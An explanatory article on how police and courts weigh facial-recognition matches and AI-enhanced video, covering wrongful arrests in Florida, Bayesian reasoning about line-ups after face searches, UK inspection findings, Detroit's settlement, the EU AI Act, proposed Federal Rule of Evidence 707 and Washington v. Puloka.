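A hospital can test its own staff before relying on them to catch the software's errors. *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (Ohio State University, 2025), from the team behind the nursing study, recommends testing people and AI together, on cases where the AI does well and cases where it does badly. For example, a screening centre could run a practice session that includes stored mammograms showing cancers the software missed. The centre would need only about 35 readings of such cancers with the software and 35 without it to detect a fall in sensitivity as large as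 the one in the eye-tracking study.

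## When a machine match justifies an arrest or a verdict

A doctor who doubts a flag can usually order another test before treating the patient. Police can arrest a person as soon as they think they have enough evidence, and someone the software wrongly identified may have to disprove the match while in jail.

### A lead, an arrest and a conviction

A face match can serve as a lead, a reason to find out more about someone. A lead needs little support because a wrong one wastes only some of an officer's time, as long as the officer is willing to drop it.

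To make an arrest, US police must have probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. In England and Wales, an officer needs reasonable grounds for suspicion and reason to think the arrest is necessary. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts do not attach percentages to these standards, and the US Supreme Court explicitly declined to do so for probable cause in 2003.

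If one search in 100 was for someone in the database, only 27% of the old British police software's matches would be correct. That is enough to justify a few hours of enquiries, but an officer who arrested everyone the software matched would arrest nearly three wrong people for each right one.

Even a correct match establishes only who is in the picture. If a camera filmed a customer leaving a shop shortly after a theft, the software may identify the customer correctly even though someone else committed the theft.

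Arrests based on live face recognition are usually easier to justify, because police often already have grounds to arrest a person on a watchlist, such as a court warrant. They only need to establish whether the passer-by is that person, which an officer can often do on the spot by checking the passer-by's identity. In retrospective facial recognition, where police search stored photographs for a face from a crime scene, the match may be the only reason to suspect the person.

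### Two arrests in Florida

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store's parking lot, then learned it was stolen and reported the theft to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. Investigators ran the lot's surveillance footage through face-recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Like other similarity scores, that figure did not mean there was an 85% chance that Richardson was the seller.

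Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. Investigators showed a photo line-up to the witness and his brother. Police then arrested Richardson in North Carolina, where he spent 33 days in custody before being held for another 53 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after 86 days. He told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

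Robert Dillon's case began when someone tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, a city next to Jacksonville. An investigator from the same sheriff's office ran photos of grainy surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon as a match. Dillon told the police he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes the match as the key evidence police used against that alibi. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the Jacksonville Beach police and others on his behalf.

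The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. Sheriff T.K. Waters had said of Dillon's case that he would throw any officer who offered a match as probable cause out of his office, and that a match needed a lot more evidence to go with it. The only other investigative step Reason could identify in Richardson's case was the line-up. Requiring police to have more than a match will therefore not prevent such arrests if a line-up is enough to meet the requirement.

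Reason cites the ACLU's count of at least 15 people, including both men, arrested in the United States since 2019 because of bad matches. CBS News says "over a dozen". These counts include only cases that became public, so they leave out people whom police released without explaining how they had found them, and innocent people who pleaded guilty to a minor charge to get home. Nobody has a reliable total of the arrests that followed correct matches either, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

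### Why a lookalike can pass a line-up

With several pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece. This is valid only if the pieces are independent once we know whether the suspect is guilty. For example, a witness would have to pick guilty suspects equally often whether or not the software had matched them, and the same must be true for innocent suspects.

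The second condition fails badly. An innocent person becomes a suspect in a face search because he looks like the culprit, and looking like the culprit is also what makes a witness pick him. The correct likelihood ratio for the witness is therefore

how often she picks a guilty suspect ÷ how often she picks an innocent one *whom the software chose for his face*.

The figures below are invented. In this example, the evidence before the line-up gives a 20% chance that the suspect is guilty, or odds of 1 to 4.

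| How police found the suspect | Picked if guilty | Picked if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of guilt after one pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tip unrelated to his looks | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| A face search | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |

The witness is equally honest and observant in both rows. Her choice adds a lot in the first row because few innocent people would happen to resemble the man she saw. It adds less in the second row because the software has already searched a large database for people who resemble him.

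A second witness makes the mistake worse. If detectives used the ratio of 12 twice, they would reach odds of 36 to 1 and put the chance of guilt at 97%. Suppose half the innocent people the software returns are strong lookalikes, whom a witness picks 70% of the time, and half are weak ones, whom she picks 10% of the time. The average is 40%, as in the table. Seven-eighths of the innocent suspects the first witness picks are strong lookalikes, so the second witness will pick 62.5% of those suspects. That is slightly more often than she would pick a guilty man, if her chance of recognising him is still 60%. The second pick therefore adds no evidence of guilt, and the chance of guilt stays near 27%.

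In its lawsuit for Dillon, the ACLU identifies another problem with the line-up. Police choose the other photographs, called fillers, to resemble the suspect rather than the culprit. A suspect chosen by software is then likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do, even if he is innocent.

Better fillers would help. Suppose all five looked as much like the person in the footage as the suspect does, and a witness still picked somebody 60% of the time when the culprit wasn't in the lineup. She would then pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time. She would also recognise a guilty suspect less often among similar faces, perhaps 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 4, so a pick would raise the chance of guilt from 20% to 50%. That is a real improvement, but the pick would still be much weaker evidence than one in an ordinary case.

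Witnesses can still be useful after a face search. A buyer who spoke to the seller for ten minutes may remember his voice, height or accent, none of which the software used. But a photo line-up tests only her memory of his face.

The same problem affects the police employee who checks the software's result. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, says an operator verifies matches from a retrospective search before passing them to investigators. The operator can reject a candidate of the wrong age or with a differently shaped ear. But if the candidate looks like the culprit, the operator will probably agree with the software, and that agreement is weak evidence of guilt.

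### Evidence that does not depend on the face

Useful corroboration comes from something an innocent lookalike would be unlikely to share with the culprit. In a car sale, this could be a fingerprint on the vehicle, the phone number the seller used, or a payment into the suspect's account.

Independent evidence must also be more common among guilty suspects than innocent ones. Suppose phone records placed Richardson's phone in Jacksonville on the day of the sale. Perhaps 80% of guilty suspects would have such a record, compared with perhaps 1% of innocent people who live in Charlotte. That ratio of 80 would raise a 20% chance of guilt to 95%. If Richardson lived in Jacksonville, his phone would probably have been there whether he was guilty or not, so the record would add almost nothing.

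Evidence can also count against a match, as Richardson's time cards did, and checking time cards takes far less effort than extraditing a man from another state. Suppose 60% of innocent suspects could produce records like these, and only 2% of guilty ones could (a colleague might have clocked in for them). The likelihood ratio is then 1 to 30, which would reduce the 27% chance of guilt after the line-up to about 1%. Even detectives who had wrongly persuaded themselves that they were 97% sure would have fallen to about 55%.

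Investigators can make a match look better supported than it is by counting the same fact twice. If software returns 20 candidates and an officer picks the one who lives near the crime scene, the address is a sensible reason to start with him. But the officer can't then present the address as independent confirmation of the match, because it was the reason for picking him.

The search for corroboration can mislead as well. An officer who looks through a suspect's home, photographs and social media for long enough will probably find a dark jacket like the one in the footage. The jacket is weak evidence if half the men in the city own one, and weaker still if the officer would have accepted a matching cap or pair of shoes instead. One safeguard is to write down, before the search, what would count against the suspect.

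### What British inspectors found

British police treat a retrospective match as intelligence, not evidence, and expect investigators to corroborate it before acting. In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) published its inspection of how well this works, based on visits to seven police forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April.

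UK police request more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Two forces each made more than 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000.

Experienced investigators generally understood the limits of the technology, but less experienced ones, who were more likely to request searches, often did not. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before taking enforcement action. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action as a result.

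A Home Office survey covered 779 users of the Police National Database, or 13% of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on face recognition in the previous year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers, apparently in the same survey, were wrong or unsure about this. Those who responded may differ from those who did not. The survey covered people with access to the database, and most existing training is for the operators who run the searches, so investigators who only receive the results may know less.

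Big Brother Watch says the report found that some officers treated the software's scores as entirely accurate. The campaign group calls a similarity score a "probability score", which shows how easily people on either side of the argument misread it. The group also cites two wrongful arrests in Britain. Alvi Choudhury spent nine hours in custody, and the case of a roofer in Harlesden, London, reached court.

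The inspectors could not establish whether the known bias in the old search software had contributed to any wrongful arrests. They report that police leaders raised the match threshold after the National Physical Laboratory measured the bias in 2024. This reduced both false and successful matches. Police leaders told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold again the same month after users complained. Lowering it may have been reasonable, but without records of which matches led to arrests, nobody can say how many people the decision affected.

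The required audits have not filled the gap. Each force is supposed to examine 1% of its search records. LBC reports figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council:

| What forces did | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

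These add up to 43, the number of local forces in England and Wales, so only 12 seem to have met the minimum. Some of the 22 may have done the work without reporting it. Even full compliance would reveal little about rare harms. If one search in 1,000 led to a wrongful arrest, about 300 people a year would be wrongfully arrested, but a 1% sample of searches would include only about three of those cases. To recognise them, an auditor would need to follow each sampled search through to the arrest and its outcome.

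HMICFRS made 16 recommendations. By the end of June 2027, every force should have a policy on these searches, the College of Policing should have reviewed the training, and the Home Office should have considered legislation and a statutory code of practice. By the end of 2027, police leaders should set requirements for the data that forces collect to help judge what the searches achieve. The inspectors also want independent oversight of all police face recognition.

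The data regulator found similar weaknesses in London. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office made 18 recommendations on the Metropolitan Police's retrospective searches, three of them urgent, and 11 on live face recognition, none of them urgent. The regulator still rated the force's controls on both as "reasonable".

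In that audit, staff said they searched the national database only if the force's own system had failed to return a match, but the force had not documented the process properly. A second search can make a match weaker evidence because it gives the software another chance to find a lookalike. A defence lawyer needs to know if the first search found nobody, because the culprit may not be in either database.

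### The police case for the technology

According to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, retrospective searches can be valuable and proportionate when police use them appropriately. They can produce a possible name in seconds and help identify missing or dead people. They also reduce the need to publish pictures of suspects in the media, a practice that can harm people who resemble the person shown.

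POST reports that the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition cameras raised 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025, of which 10 were wrong, and that they led to 962 arrests. Fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest, partly because watchlists can include people whom police want to check but have no grounds to arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

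The Home Office says face recognition helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* compared this with the available records and, apart from the 962 arrests in London, found signs of perhaps a few dozen from live cameras elsewhere. The Home Office's figure may include retrospective searches, but the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record even of arrests and convictions from live face recognition. Forces generally could not show HMICFRS inspectors that retrospective searches had improved their performance.

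In Croydon, south London, the police used live cameras mounted on street furniture from October 2025 to March 2026. The Home Office credits the cameras with 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also says that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

The arrests are good evidence that the cameras found wanted people, although some might have been caught anyway. It is much less clear that the cameras caused the fall in crime. Officers waited nearby to make stops, so the area had extra police as well as cameras, and crime may also have been falling in places without cameras. A fair test would compare Croydon with similar areas that received the same number of officers but no cameras.

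The Metropolitan Police also says the pilot scanned almost half a million people and raised one false alert. Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, points out that the force had not released its full evaluation. The force told Statewatch that its annual report, due around October 2026, would include information on the project. In November, Biometric Update noted that the force had still not published that report.

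### Rules on what must accompany a match

Safeguards differ in whether they require further evidence or only a further look at the same faces.

| Place | What the rule requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | An alert alone is not grounds for arrest | Police policy for the 2026 live trial |
| Detroit | Independent evidence before a line-up or an arrest | Court-enforced settlement, 2024 |
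| England and Wales | Corroboration of retrospective matches before action | Police guidance, with a law planned |
| European Union | Separate confirmation by two competent people | Due to apply from 2 December 2027, with exceptions |

Detroit's rule came from the arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurred frame of security video to an old driving licence photograph. Police then showed a line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not seen the theft, only the same video that the software had searched with, so she was making nearly the same comparison by eye.

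Under the 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a face match, or only on a match followed by a line-up. Before holding a line-up, they must have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers in the technology's risks and to audit earlier cases in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce these terms for four years.

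Under the same rule, Jacksonville's police could not have arrested Richardson without other evidence. The rule may also force police to release a guilty suspect whose only link to the crime is a match and a witness. Using the numbers above, that combination is right about 27% of the time, so the rule still seems worthwhile. With a sharp image, better software and a smaller database, the combination could be right far more often, and the rule would then protect more guilty people.

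Western Australia's policy does not allow an arrest based on an alert alone, but the reported wording does not specify what else is enough. This gap matters less for live alerts than for retrospective searches, because an officer responding to a live alert can check the person's identity on the spot.

When a system identifies someone at a distance, the European Union's AI Act requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement as disproportionate, so it may not apply where a mistake does the most harm. The rule was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it.

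Two reviewers are better than one, but by less than it seems. If each wrongly accepted 40% of lookalikes and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 16%. But they compare the same two photographs, so they will often make the same mistake, and the true figure is probably between 16% and 40%. The Act separately forbids police from making a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a retrospective match. That rule is closer to Detroit's approach, but it doesn't explicitly restrict line-ups as Detroit's does.

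The UK plans to legislate through its Police Reform Bill. In November 2026, the Home Office promised independent testing for bias, a legal code of practice, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Police would be allowed to use face recognition only where they believed wanted people could be present. The Home Office says in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that the law will set out specific powers and obligations for users of such technology.

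The restriction on location applies only to live cameras, so it would not protect someone whom a retrospective search wrongly picked from the 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database. The announcement includes no rule on what evidence police need besides a match before an arrest, but the code of practice could add one. A useful rule would define corroboration as evidence that does not depend on the person's appearance and require officers to record it before the arrest.

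### Machine output in court

A jury may never hear about a face match that started a case. Prosecutors can call the witness who picked the defendant from a line-up without explaining why his photograph was in it. The jurors will then tend to give her choice the weight it would have in the first row of the table above, even though the second row describes the case.

The defence can correct this only if it knows about the search. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the software that had led police to a robbery suspect, including its error rates. After a search in New Jersey found no match, detectives sent the footage to New York's police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga. Witnesses later picked him from line-ups. With the disclosed material, a defence expert could ask how many other candidates the software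 returned and whether anyone had edited the picture first.

US federal courts have a gap in their rules for machine output offered as evidence. Rule 702 requires an expert who testifies to use reliable methods, but a party might instead offer the output through a witness who simply ran the program. The ban on hearsay usually doesn't exclude the output, because it covers statements by people. The party must still show that the program produces accurate results, but judges can accept fairly thin support for that.

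Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, published for comment in August 2025, would close the gap. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, and Rule 702 would have applied had a person given the same evidence, the judge could admit it only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The party offering it would have to show that each was more likely than not satisfied. For a face match, the requirements would raise questions like these:

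- Would the output help the jury? A raw score of 85 may not, if nobody can say how often wrong matches reach it.
- Did the system have sufficient data? A grainy, side-on frame may contain too little detail.
- Are the methods reliable? The party would need error rates from an independent test of the same version.
- Did the system apply them reliably in this case? Results from passport-style photographs would not establish that it works on footage from a dark street.

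The proposal exempts "simple scientific instruments", so nobody would need to validate an ordinary thermometer.

The Department of Justice cast the advisory committee's only vote against publishing the proposal, and some lawyers agreed that the existing rules were enough. Others feared that a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to call experts. The opposing lawyer can ask an expert about training data and known failures, but can't cross-examine a program. There was also concern that "machine-generated evidence" could cover a great deal of routine software, and the proposal does not define a simple instrument.

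The worry about missing experts is probably the most serious. A party could meet the requirements with written test results, but a judge would struggle to decide whether those results applied to a particular blurred image without someone to explain them. The rule might therefore lead parties to call an expert, the opposite of what its critics feared. The committees responsible for the rule held it back in May and June 2026, so judges still have to use the existing rules.

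Rule 707 would not have helped Richardson or Dillon. It concerns federal courts, and the federal rules of evidence do not apply when a judge decides whether to issue an arrest warrant. Neither man's case reached a verdict, and the harm came from the arrest and detention.

### Enhanced video in *Washington v. Puloka*

The defence sometimes wants to use machine output too, as in *Washington v. Puloka* (2024). Prosecutors accused Joshua Puloka of killing three people outside a bar near Seattle in 2021, and he claimed self-defence. A bystander had filmed part of the shooting on a phone, and the defence wanted to show the jury a version that an expert had sharpened with commercial AI software from Topaz Labs.

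Washington's state courts follow the *Frye* test, which admits a new scientific method only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it, so the choice of community mattered. The defence's expert came from creative video production, where people routinely use such software and judge it by how good the result looks. The judge decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who need to know whether each detail in the footage was in front of the camera.

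The prosecution's forensic video analyst testified that the enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original and that the software had added and altered detail. The defence's expert did not know which videos the developers had used to train the software or whether it used generative AI.

The enhanced version looked sharp because a model had added edges and textures learned from other videos, and jurors could not tell by looking which of these details the original recording supported. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, so the number of pixels was not the problem.

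The judge excluded the enhanced video in March 2024. He found that forensic analysts had not accepted or peer-reviewed the method, and that the video could confuse the jury and lead to a separate dispute about the software during the trial. The original recording remained available as evidence.

A sharpened video that supports a defendant's account does not show that his account fits the recording any better than the prosecution's does. The same blurred frame might be compatible with a hand holding a gun and with one holding a phone, and the software would display only one of them. There is an argument for treating the defence more leniently, because a defendant only has to leave a reasonable doubt, so perhaps jurors should see the video and decide for themselves. But an exhibit that showed both versions, with an expert to explain why the recording cannot show which is correct, would be a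 more honest basis for doubt.

A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts or exclude every enhanced video in future. To support using such a video, a party could film scenes with known contents on the same model of phone, at a similar distance and in similar light, then enhance the clips and count how often the software added or removed an object that mattered. If it never did so in 300 clips, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1%. The judge in Puloka's case had no such test to consider.
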